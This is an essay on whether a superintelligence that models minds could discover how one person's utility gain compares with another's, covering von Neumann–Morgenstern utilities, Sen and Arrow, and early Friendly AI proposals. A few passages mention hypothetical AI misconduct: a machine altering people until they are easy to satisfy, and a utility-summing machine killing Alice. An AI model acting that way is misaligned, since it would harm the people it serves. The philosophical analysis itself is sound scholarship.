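# Could a Superintelligence That Models Minds Discover How One Person's Gain Compares with Another's?

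## What it means to compare one person's gain with another's

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgment that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more from some change than another does. People make such judgments often. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) describes someone who cannot use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most. Voters and officials face the same problem on a larger scale when they ask which group would benefit most from public help, as does anyone who tries to add up what many people want. Hardly any policy suits everybody, so calculating a total requires a definite weight for one person's loss against another's gain.

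Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether comparisons between one person's gain and another's can be true at all. Some early writers on Friendly AI (the project of designing an extremely capable AI that acts for the good of humanity) assumed that a machine able to model human brains in detail could discover these comparisons that way. Here, "the extrapolator" means such a machine, a hypothetical superintelligence that models people's minds and works out what they would want if they were better informed. What it could find depends a good deal on what "utility" means, and writers have used the word in at least three senses.

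### Pleasure, preference and well-being

The oldest of the three is felt pleasure. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), a founding work of mathematical economics, Jevons set out to treat economics as a "Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". He considered a feeling to be a quantity with two dimensions, intensity and duration, so two days of happiness at the same intensity amount to twice as much as one day.

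Most economists now use "utility" to mean only an index of preference, a set of numbers assigned to options so that whichever option a person prefers gets the higher number. A higher number doesn't imply a better feeling. If a woman wants her grandchildren to prosper after her death, that outcome has a high utility for her, even though she won't be alive to feel anything when it happens.

The third sense is well-being, or how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out three accounts: pleasant experience, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. According to the entry, comparisons are hardest to justify if well-being is pleasure, because each person's pleasure is private. They are easier if well-being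 is the satisfaction of desires, because an observer can then match one person's best and worst outcomes with another's, but someone who has learned to want very little then counts as well off. Goods such as income or the ability to move about are easier still to compare, though they leave out a lot of what people care about.

So two people who argue about whether Ann gains more than Ben may be arguing about different quantities. Ann may want something badly, feel little when she gets it, and benefit from it moderately. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* accordingly treats the choice of what to compare as a question that comes before any question about whether comparison is possible. (Its own choice is the strength of preferences.)

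### How gambles give preferences a size

An ordinal utility function records only the order of a person's preferences. If Carla prefers a week by the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a week in hospital, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and 300, 2 and 1 represent it just as well. A cardinal utility function also records how large the step from hospital to home is relative to the step from home to the sea.

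Preferences don't obviously have sizes. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive sizes from choices under risk. We give the sea the number 1 and hospital the number 0, then offer Carla a choice between a week at home for certain and a gamble that gives her the sea with probability p and hospital otherwise. She will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and stay at home if p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, home gets the number 0.7. If her preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, numbers found this way predict all her choices, because she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

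The sizes of the steps now correspond to preferences between gambles. Under Harsanyi's general rule, saying that a person gains more from moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ means that she prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. For Carla, the step from hospital to home (0.7) is larger than the step from home to the sea (0.3), which means that she would rather stay at home for certain than toss a coin between the sea and hospital.

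The choice of 0 for the hospital and 1 for the sea was arbitrary, and 32 and 212 would have worked just as well. If we multiply all of Carla's utilities by a positive number a and add any number b, the expected utility E of every gamble becomes a·E + b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Other changes can alter the ranking. Squaring her utilities, for instance, turns home into 0.49 but leaves the coin toss at 0.5, so we would wrongly predict that she tosses the coin. Her preferences therefore fix her vNM utility except for its zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in where zero lies and how big a degree is.

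Whether the resulting numbers matter morally is a separate dispute. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that the numbers merely reflect a taste or distaste for gambling, and Harsanyi rejected the objection. The discussion below relies only on the numbers being the best-defined measure of preference strength available for one person.

### Ann, Ben and a factor of two

The free unit becomes a serious problem with two people. Suppose a choice between two options, P and L, affects only Ann and Ben. Ann's vNM utility is 1 under P and 3 under L. Ben's is 3 under P and 2 under L. Adding their utilities ranks L above P, 5 to 4.

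Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 would not change his choice in any gamble. But P would now total 1 + 9 = 10 and L would total 3 + 6 = 9, so P would have the larger total.

If Ben's numbers are multiplied by k, P totals 1 + 3k and L totals 3 + 2k, so P has the higher total when k is greater than 2, and the two options tie when k is exactly 2. Going from P to L, Ann gains two of her units and Ben loses one of his. L is therefore better on a sum if one of Ben's units is worth less than two of Ann's, and worse if it is worth more. Neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's determine which is the case, so the exchange rate between their units has to come from something else.

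Shifting all of Ben's numbers up or down by the same amount, by contrast, doesn't change which option has the larger sum, because both totals change equally. It does affect other rules, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is better off. The last column below shows which option maximin picks.

| Ben's numbers | P (Ann, Ben) | L (Ann, Ben) | Larger sum | Better for the worst off |
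|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | L (5 to 4) | L (2 to 1) |
| Multiplied by 3 | 1, 9 | 3, 6 | P (10 to 9) | L (3 to 1) |
| Reduced by 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | L (3 to 2) | P (1 to 0) |

The two rules respond to different things because they require different comparisons. A level comparison ranks how well off two people are, for example by saying that Ann under P is worse off than Ben under L. A unit comparison measures one person's gain or loss against another's, for example by saying that Ann's gain from the move to L is twice Ben's loss. Maximin needs level comparisons because it has to identify who is worst off, while a sum needs only unit comparisons. Harsanyi observes that everyday judgments mostly concern units. The man with the concert ticket wants to know which friend's evening will improve most, and learning which friend has the happiest life overall doesn't help him.

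In general, levels can be comparable between people without gains being comparable, and the reverse. But Harsanyi shows that views about what can be compared constrain each other. Anyone who accepts comparisons of gains between people has to accept that each person's own gains have sizes, and so cannot remain a pure ordinalist. And anyone who accepts both cardinal utilities and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains. Suppose Ann under P is exactly as well off as Ben under L, and Ann under L is exactly as well off as Ben under P. Then Ann gains exactly as much as Ben loses, so one of Ben's units must equal two of Ann's, and the sum of their utilities is the same under P and L. The two matched levels calibrate one person's scale against the other's, as the freezing and boiling points of water calibrate one thermometer against another. An extrapolator that already had both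 people's vNM utilities could therefore work out the exchange rate from two exact level matches at different heights on the scale, without looking for it directly.

### Sen's informational bases

The economist Amartya Sen generalized these observations in 1970. His idea was to ask, of any set of utility numbers, which changes to the numbers leave the information in them untouched. The more changes make no difference, the less the numbers mean, and the fewer rules can use them. Each answer is an informational basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven, here in plain words:

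| Basis | Changes that make no difference | What is comparable between people | A rule that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparability | Stretch or squeeze each person's numbers separately, keeping their order | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Cardinal, no comparability | Multiply and shift each person's numbers separately | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
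| Ordinal, comparable levels | Stretch or squeeze everyone's numbers in the same way | Levels | Maximin |
| Cardinal, comparable units | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor, shift each separately | Gains and losses | Sum |
| Ordinal, common zero | Stretch or squeeze separately, leaving zero in place | Who is above or below zero | Counting the people below zero |
| Cardinal, full comparability | Multiply and shift everyone's numbers by the same amounts | Levels, gains and losses | Maximin or sum |
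| Ratio scale, full comparability | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor | Levels, gains and losses, zero | Sum with extra weight for the badly off |

Arrow's conditions come from his famous impossibility theorem of 1951. He asked for a rule that accepts any combination of individual rankings, always returns a complete and consistent social ranking, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options by looking only at people's preferences between those two, and has no dictator. With three or more options no such rule exists. Sen proved that replacing the rankings with cardinal utilities changes nothing as long as those utilities remain incomparable. This is an important result for the extrapolator. It could know Ann's and Ben's attitudes to every possible gamble, to any number of decimal places, and still be in the second row of the table. Comparability of some kind, whether of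 levels, of units or of a zero, is what makes rules possible that satisfy all of Arrow's demands. (Leximin, the refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst off, is another such rule, and it too needs only levels.)

Society could avoid comparisons by giving up one of Arrow's conditions instead, as voting does. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) concludes that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading but defensible on a broader one. Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, the result between two options can depend on where voters place the others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, fifteen voters rank four options, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then reorders his ranking without changing his mind about x and z, and x beats z by 52 to 51.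 Voting is even less help with Ann and Ben. Each prefers a different option, so a rule that uses only their rankings, and favours neither person and neither option, can only declare a tie.

Work on AI has used the same classification. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an aligned agent as one whose actions always maximize expected social welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. They calculate social welfare from individuals' utilities, using a formula that can be an average, a minimum or something in between, and note that the choice of formula depends mostly on the informational basis. They also confine everyone's reported utilities to a scale with a fixed top and bottom, but rightly warn that this does not make the reports comparable. If Ann and Ben both answer on a scale from 1 to 10, Ben's 10 may not be as good for him as Ann's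 10 is for her.

### Unknowable, or not there to be known

Jevons noticed the missing exchange rate long before there were vNM utilities. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, he remarks that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever discover this if the difference ran in the same proportion through all its feelings. If Ben minds rain a thousand times as much as Ann does, and enjoys tea a thousand times as much, he will walk just as far in the rain for a cup of tea as she will. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," Jevons concludes. He doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, so he proposed to estimate them from their effects on the will, as physicists estimate gravity from the swing of a pendulum. But a person's decisions show only how that person's own motives compare with one another. He added that economics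 had no need of comparisons between minds, which is fair enough for a theory of prices, but anyone deciding between P and L does need them.

Jevons makes two claims in this passage without separating them. Supposing that one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another implies that there is a difference between them, though nobody can detect it. But he also writes that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible", which sounds more like a denial that there is any difference to detect. On the first claim, comparing two people's feelings is like asking how many birds were alive on the day Julius Caesar died, which has an exact answer that nobody will ever know. On the second, it is like asking whether a metre is more than a kilogram, which has no answer however good our instruments are.

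In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) grants that comparisons are underdetermined, because even the strongest empirical evidence he considers is compatible with more than one exchange rate. This implies that they are indeterminate, meaning that they have no right answer, only if we also assume that there is no truth of the matter beyond the evidence. That assumption needs its own argument. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, similarly separates two sceptical worries. One is that comparing would require getting inside other people's minds, and the other is that everything true of each individual, considered separately, fits a whole range of welfare numbers.

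Harsanyi thought the sceptics had confused the difficulty of comparing people's gains with the comparisons being meaningless. His own method was to imagine having another person's tastes as well as their circumstances. People who compare gains this way, or any other way, will often be wrong, but the possibility of error doesn't make their judgments meaningless. He conceded that some cases may be impossible to judge. For example, he might have no way to tell whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy himself are enjoying it enormously or deceiving themselves. Lionel Robbins, the economist whom Harsanyi names as a very influential opponent of such comparisons, would not have accepted that only unusual cases are a problem.

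A machine that models minds would greatly reduce the obstacle of access. It could in principle predict every choice Ann and Ben would make and trace the processes behind their reports of pleasure and pain, so it would not be limited to inferring feelings from their effects, as in Jevons's pendulum analogy. If Ben's feelings really are three times as strong as their outward effects suggest, the model might well capture the difference. But if there is no fact about how his utilities compare with Ann's, even a complete model of both brains will not contain one.

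Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 may describe a Ben for whom everything matters three times as much, or the same Ben on a different scale. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a change in well-being from a change of scale, and they propose a version that tracks the scales explicitly. The extrapolator needs this distinction. If utility is felt pleasure, a threefold difference could be a real difference between two minds, which the extrapolator could look for. But if utility is only an index of choices, tripling Ben's numbers changes nothing about him, and no amount of detail about his brain will show whether one of his units is worth more than two of Ann's.

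## What early Friendly AI writers expected a model of the brain to reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out the best-known early plan for an extrapolator in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the first superintelligence should find out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those improved wishes agree.

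He explains "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that the talk of danger is a rationalization, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. A model of Fred's mind can therefore reveal which of his wishes rest on mistakes, including mistakes about himself.

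Yudkowsky remarks that a person's volition can't be observed directly, so the machine needs facts about the person, which might include "a complete readout of your brain-state". The machine then does "something complicated" with these facts and produces an account of what the person would want. Yudkowsky admits that naming this step doesn't specify it, and jokes that one could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

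### Strong wishes and weak ones

When people's improved wishes conflict, the machine has to compare how strongly they hold them. Yudkowsky didn't want a majority vote. He suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. If the machine just multiplied the number of people by the average strength of their wishes, the 10% would have to want their outcome six times as strongly as the 60% want theirs. He never gives a unit for measuring that strength.

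He does say that "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy" add strength to a wish. A wish can have one without the other. Ann may be furious about something she would drop after an hour's discussion, while Ben is calm about a conviction that no argument would shift. The machine would have to determine how Ann's fury compares with other people's, and how much fury offsets a given amount of conviction.

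His other quantities are easier to compare between people than strength, which needs an exchange rate between one person's scale and another's. "Spread" means unpredictability in what someone would want, and a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow is the same chance for Ann as for Ben. "Muddle" means self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. A machine could perhaps count such contradictions without knowing how much anybody cares.

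The plan also includes a safeguard: if humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guess. But Yudkowsky counts spread and muddle as chaos, and a missing exchange rate is neither. Even without an exchange rate, Ann can be perfectly clear that she wants option L, and Ben that he wants option P. If the programmers had put in an arbitrary rate, the machine would return a definite answer without triggering the safeguard.

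Yudkowsky himself called spread, muddle and his third quantity, distance, ad hoc. In a part of the essay written two days after the rest, he also demoted the rules about strength to optional features of a "Nice Place to Live". The first machine would then only have to determine what humanity would like to run in its place. But to get one answer from billions of people, it would still need some way of combining their wishes, and people who disagree about the weights are likely to disagree about the replacement too.

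### Asking what people would decide

On 12 June 2004 Yudkowsky posted *Re: Collective Volition* (2004) to SL4, a mailing list that hosted many early discussions of Friendly AI. He disagreed with another member, who had described collective volition (another name for the proposal) as data from which the AI learns what people want. Humans don't maximize expected utility, he argued, so copying a utility function from a person into a machine is too simple a picture. He preferred to treat a person as a process that produces decisions, and a utility function as one possible summary of that process. In his view, the machine should therefore work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is a more general question than what humankind would want. He also worried that a machine whose fixed goal was to satisfy human utility functions could succeed by altering people until they were easy to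 satisfy.

For a single person this is an improvement. As Yudkowsky points out, expected utility was originally a summary of consistent decisions, and people still make decisions when theirs are inconsistent. But humankind has no single brain to simulate. Ann would choose L and Ben would choose P, and their joint choice depends on how they make it. If they vote, they tie. If they bargain, the result depends on what each can do without the other's consent. If they talk it over, Ben may give in because he comes to think Ann's gain matters more, or only because she is more stubborn.

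A perfect simulation could predict the outcome of each procedure, but it wouldn't show which procedure to use. When two people want opposite things, that choice determines the outcome just as an exchange rate between their gains would. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to include people growing up together, which might remove some disagreements and the need to compare gains in those cases. Where disagreement remains, asking what people would decide replaces the problem of comparing their gains with the problem of choosing a procedure. Still, the message makes clear that he wasn't picturing a brain with a utility function written somewhere inside it.

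### Freeman's integers

The most explicit argument about comparison from this period came three years later, in an exchange on the same list between Tim Freeman and Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Freeman had written a paper describing an AI that watches how people behave, looks for the simplest explanations of their behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, and then acts on a weighted combination of the inferred utilities. Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, had some criticisms of the design but thought it came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power.

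Dai objected that there is no obvious way to average several agents' utilities when each agent's unit is arbitrary, as Ann and Ben illustrate. He called this a well-known problem. In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) answered that his AI stores each utility as a whole number with a maximum, say from 0 to 1023. Many of the constants one might multiply by would push the numbers past the maximum, and the program would discard them. He wrote that "the arithmetic is clear" when everybody is on the same range.

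It is clear, but it doesn't answer Dai. Ann's utilities are 1 under P and 3 under L, and Ben's are 3 under P and 2 under L, so L has the larger sum. If we multiply Ben's utilities by any number from 3 to 341, P has the larger sum. Ben's original utilities and all these multiples fit between 0 and 1023, so the maximum excludes only multiples above 341.

Freeman could require every person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1023 for the best. This normalization rule would put different people's utilities on one scale by stipulation, without measuring how much Ben cares. Without the rule, the scale would depend on the bias of Freeman's program toward simple explanations. Ben's influence would then depend partly on which version of his numbers was easiest to compute, which doesn't measure how much he cares either.

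### If people can compare, can a machine?

Freeman also gave an argument that doesn't depend on any particular scale. He wrote that he wants to stay alive tomorrow, that Dai probably wants to eat dinner tomorrow, and that everyone will agree the desire to live is greater. So people do make interpersonal comparisons. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following step-by-step rules, and Freeman concluded from it that an algorithm for comparing utilities must exist.

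The thesis covers only rule-following, so the argument also assumes that a computer could reproduce whatever goes on in a brain when someone makes a judgment. If it could, some program would give the same verdicts as a human judge. But some program would also give the same verdicts as an astrologer about which couples will be happy, and nobody would count that as evidence for astrology. Freeman's argument shows that a machine could imitate human comparisons, but not that those comparisons are true.

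The answer may also depend on whom the program imitates. A program modelled on Freeman and one modelled on Dai might both put survival above dinner and still disagree about Ann and Ben. Agreement about life and dinner rules out some extreme exchange rates, but Ann and Ben's case depends on a factor of only two.

The argument does refute anyone who thinks that no machine could make such comparisons. It also challenges sceptics somewhat, because they have to explain why people agree so readily about life and dinner if there is no right answer. They can give at least two explanations. People resemble one another, so they may project their own priorities onto others in similar ways. Or they may be expressing a shared moral view that survival comes before meals, without having measured anybody's desires. To establish that a machine would be discovering how gains compare, and not just imitating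 human verdicts, Freeman would have to show that those verdicts respond to some real quantity in the people compared.

He added that a Friendly AI will have to compare people anyway, because it will often have to choose between helping one and helping another. It will certainly have to choose, but it could choose at random, so the need to choose doesn't show that there is a correct comparison.

Freeman didn't intend the AI to rely on inferred utilities alone. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, a message sent a few weeks later, Freeman (2007) explains that the AI multiplies each person's gains by a "compassion" coefficient and each person's losses by a "respect" coefficient, both set by the designer. If the two were equal, he thought, the AI would take money or even internal organs from one person whenever another needed them slightly more. If respect were far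 greater than compassion, the AI would do almost nothing, since nearly every action harms somebody a little. He guessed that respect should be about 10 times compassion.

With that ratio, and with each of Ben's units worth k of Ann's, the machine would move from P to L only if k were below 0.2, and from L to P only if k were above 20. Between those values, it would change nothing. This precaution is sensible because a machine that misjudges the exchange rate by a factor of three or four will often do no harm, but the machine still needs a rough exchange rate. Freeman's method for improving on his guess was to show the AI videos of violent crime and have it compare the victims' losses with the perpetrators' gains, but that comparison already requires a common scale.

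### Alice and the cookie

People on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate continued, later argued about the same kind of scaling. Critics of adding utilities often bring up the "utility monster", a being who gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum would mean giving it everything. If everyone's utilities have to run from 0 to 1, no one can claim a larger range. But someone could still sway the result in their favor by rating every small disappointment near 0.

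In the comments on Scott Alexander's *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011), a defender of the 0-to-1 scale answered that this strategy has a drawback, because a person who cares more about one thing must then care less about something else. He gave the example of Alice, who is obsessed with cookies, and Bob, who is normal except that he dislikes Alice. For both of them, the torture of everybody has utility 0 and getting everything they want has utility 1.

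| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| No cookie, Alice lives | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No cookie, Alice dies | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Alice gets the cookie if there is one. Otherwise, the machine kills her, because her death raises Bob's utility by 0.1 and lowers hers by only 0.05. Her loss is that small because the cookie accounts for so much of her utility scale that little is left for staying alive.

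If these numbers are Alice's vNM utilities, they show only how her own desires compare with each other. She would take a gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of a cookie over living without a cookie, so perhaps she does care very little about a life without cookies, and one could defend the machine on that ground. But knowing that the cookie matters eighteen times as much to her as survival without it doesn't tell us how much her survival matters to her compared with how much her absence would please Bob. If we multiply Alice's utilities by anything greater than 2, she lives, so in this example her life depends on the decision to start both scales at 0 and end them at 1.

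### Mennen on disputes without an answer

Alex Mennen (2013) illustrates the difficulty in a LessWrong post, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, with an example involving you, another person and three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z. Your utilities are 0, 1 and 3. The other person gives his as 0, 2000 and 1000, adds the two sets together and concludes that Y is best. You object that he has inflated his numbers and that they should be 0, 2 and 1, which makes Z best. "There is no objective way to resolve this dispute," Mennen writes, though anyone who wants to build a machine that maximizes total preference satisfaction has to resolve it somehow.

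He tried to fix this by rescaling each person's utilities to have the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers are spread around their average. Z then beats Y by 3.63 to 3.25. Now suppose X turns out to be impossible. Both people liked X least, so losing it shouldn't matter. But removing X changes the standard deviations, and with them the exchange rate between the two people, so Y and Z come out exactly equal when we rescale again.

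Mennen also noticed that the problem can arise within one person. Someone prefers C to B and B to A, but thinks it equally likely that C beats A by twice as much as B does or by ten times as much. She can take B for certain or a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. Which option is better depends on how we scale utility under the two hypotheses, even though her uncertainty stays the same. If we set A at 0 and B at 1 under both, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.2 and B has 1. If we instead set A at 0 and C at 1, the gamble has 0.2 and B has 0.3.

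Yudkowsky's machine would need a common unit even before it compared two people. He expected some people's volitions to show spread, so that a complete readout of Fred's brain might lead to several possible later Freds who want different things. To act for Fred, the machine would need that unit to weigh those Freds against one another.

Mennen (2013), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, nevertheless recommended adding people's utilities. He relied on Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, any rule that respects unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so Mennen advised people to "agree on some way to normalize" and then add. When a commenter raised the utility monster, the reply was that a small enough coefficient would stop it from acting like one. Another commenter asked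 whether the aim was altruism or bargaining, since people who expect to lose from a Friendly AI have a reason to shut it down. In both exchanges the weights were something for people to set, and nobody suggested that a better brain model would find them.

### From a brain to a utility function

An extrapolator needs both Ann's and Ben's utility functions before it can compare them, and complete brain data don't automatically supply either one. Even if a file recorded the state and connections of every neuron in Ann's brain, and a simulator correctly predicted what she would do in any situation, the file would have no entry for how much she wants L. Someone would still have to specify what in the file counts as wanting something and how to turn that into a number.

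Alexander doubted that there are true preferences to extract. People run out of burning buildings, which suggests a strong wish not to die, but most decline to have their bodies frozen for possible later revival, which suggests a weak one. He thought it a mistake to look for a single quantity in the brain that explains both. In his view, a fire triggers flight, thinking about old age doesn't trigger a call to a cryonics company, and "preference" is a label that people put on such tendencies afterwards. One commenter replied that preferences could be real without having a location, just as a pixel really is red even though no single bit in the image file makes it red. That seems right, but the designers of an image format write down a rule for decoding it, and nobody has written one for brains.

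Two later proposals tried to supply such a rule. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, a paper first published in 2015, starts from a toy universe of cells that change state according to fixed laws. Some patterns of cells may be agents, but nothing marks them as such. To find out what a pattern s wants, Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about its purpose and applies Bayes' theorem:

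P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer trying to maximize u would have chosen the pattern s. P(u) is the plausibility of u before considering s, and simpler functions count as more plausible. The pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by P(u | s). Total welfare is the sum over all patterns at all times.

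Oesterheld says openly that this doesn't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in the sum, and he decides to "ignore the problem" or hope that treating every pattern by the same method is fair enough. His formula shows how little the evidence can help. A designer who wants to maximize u would choose the same patterns as one who wants to maximize 2u, so P(s | u) equals P(s | 2u). It follows that

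P(2u | s) / P(u | s) = P(2u) / P(u)

Everything on the right-hand side was there before anyone examined the pattern. However much detail the machine collects about s, it never learns whether s should have the larger scale or the smaller one. (A model in which agents make fewer mistakes when more is at stake could tell u from 2u, but only by assuming that carefulness measures strength of desire.)

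June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) deals more directly with human brains and makes even stronger assumptions, giving the machine unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. For each brain, the machine searches for the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and makes it look as rational as possible. It then works out what the person would value if they better met their own standards for deciding what to value. Ku wrote the proposal as a computer program, and said that only one component was uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it.

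Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), ends with a "social welfare function" that finds something like a centre of gravity among everyone's values. Before this step, the machine translates each person's concepts into the events in the world they refer to. This ensures that Ann and Ben are ranking the same outcomes, but it doesn't equate the units in which their values are measured.

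A reader noticed that Ku's utilities recorded only the order of outcomes, so they couldn't settle a choice between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have people's preferences range over gambles. This would give each person vNM utilities, which still lack a common unit. The reader also pointed out that merging two outcomes that everybody agrees are the same changes the distances between people's rankings, and therefore the compromise. Ku replied that this first version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world. So even if the AI modelled every adult brain completely, the balance between Ann and Ben would depend on how finely the world is divided into outcomes.

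### How common the assumption was

Early Friendly AI writers rarely, if ever, said explicitly that a good enough brain model would reveal the exchange rate between two people. Yudkowsky wrote as though strengths of wishes came in a common unit, but he didn't claim that a brain scan would show it. Freeman did claim that comparison is computable, but his machine was to learn from behaviour, and its scale came from a programming decision. Dai objected as soon as he had read the paper, so people on these lists already knew about the difficulty in 2007. Mennen, Oesterheld and Ku all left the exchange rate to some step other than modelling minds.

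These few essays, messages and comments suggest that writers on Friendly AI more often postponed the question than answered it, though they can't show what most people working on Friendly AI believed. The writers described in detail how a machine might learn what one person wants, but used words such as "strength", "average" or "centre of gravity" for the step of combining different people's wants. Of everything they mention, the "stronger emotions" in Yudkowsky's essay are the most likely candidate for something a brain model could measure in two people and compare.

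## The position that comparisons are facts about pleasure and pain

If Ann's anger can be stronger than Ben's in the same sense that it can be stronger today than it was yesterday, there is a fact for a machine that models both of them to discover. Hedonic realism is the view that at least pleasure and pain have real intensities that can be compared between people in this way. Jevons imagined one mind a thousand times more susceptible than another. If hedonic realism is true, those two minds would really differ, even if the two people always made the same choices.

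Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives an example that makes this position attractive. Mack and Jenny would choose the same thing from any pair of options, but Mack is persistently happy and Jenny persistently sad, or perhaps Mack enjoys getting what he wants much more than she does. A complete record of their choices would not show this difference, yet most people would think it matters to how well off they are. Sevilla concludes that comparisons must take account of "evaluative attitudes", the feelings that present a person's life as good or bad, such as happiness, boredom or a sense of purpose.

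The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has defended a version of hedonic realism for decades. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), he argues that interpersonal comparisons are judgments of fact, even though people often have to guess at them. The judgment that Ann will gain more than Ben will lose is not a moral recommendation, because someone who wanted to minimize welfare could accept it and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. The realist still has to say what the fact consists of.

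### From Bentham's list to the hedonimeter

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, listed seven things that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, how likely it is to lead to more feelings of the same kind, how likely it is to lead to feelings of the opposite kind, and how many people it affects. Only intensity lacks an obvious measure. Certainty is a probability, duration and nearness are times, and the number of people is a count. We can assess the two items about later feelings by applying the same list to those feelings.

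Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), reached the same point by adding the number of people to Jevons's two dimensions of intensity and time. He wrote that counting people is "an affair of census" and measuring time "an affair of clockwork", but intensity was harder to measure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) presents his early work as an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science using evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli.

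To show that exact measurement is at least conceivable, Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continuously registers how much pleasure a person feels. Its needle fluctuates with the person's passions, steadies during intellectual work, stays near zero for hours and occasionally shoots up. A moving plate records the needle's height as a curve, and the area between the curve and the zero line is the person's happiness over that period. Adding up the areas for everyone gives total happiness.

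He noticed that clock time might be the wrong measure, since thoughts and feelings can run faster in one state than in another. A state three steps above zero that runs at double speed should count for six, and a state two steps above zero that runs at normal speed should count for two. He doubted that this correction mattered much, because people probably account for both speed and intensity when they judge how pleasant something is. But the hedonimeter would still need marks on its vertical scale, and those marks would have to mean the same on Ann's machine as on Ben's.

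### The smallest step a person can feel

Edgeworth took his unit from the psychophysics of Gustav Fechner. People notice a change in weight or brightness only if it is large enough, and Fechner treated every just noticeable change as an equal step in sensation. Edgeworth proposed to do the same for pleasure. If Ann likes her coffee sweet, she may prefer two spoons of sugar to one and a half but be unable to tell 1.8 spoons from 1.7. The smallest improvement she can feel is one unit of pleasure.

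He argued that these units are equal roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that someone prefers one just perceivable increment of pleasure to another.
2. The only relevant reason for this preference is that the preferred increment is more pleasant.
3. If it is more pleasant, it must consist of at least two just perceivable increments.
4. But by assumption it is only one, so neither increment can be better than the other.

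Edgeworth called the equality of the increments "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory that we should treat cases as equally likely when we see no relevant difference between them.

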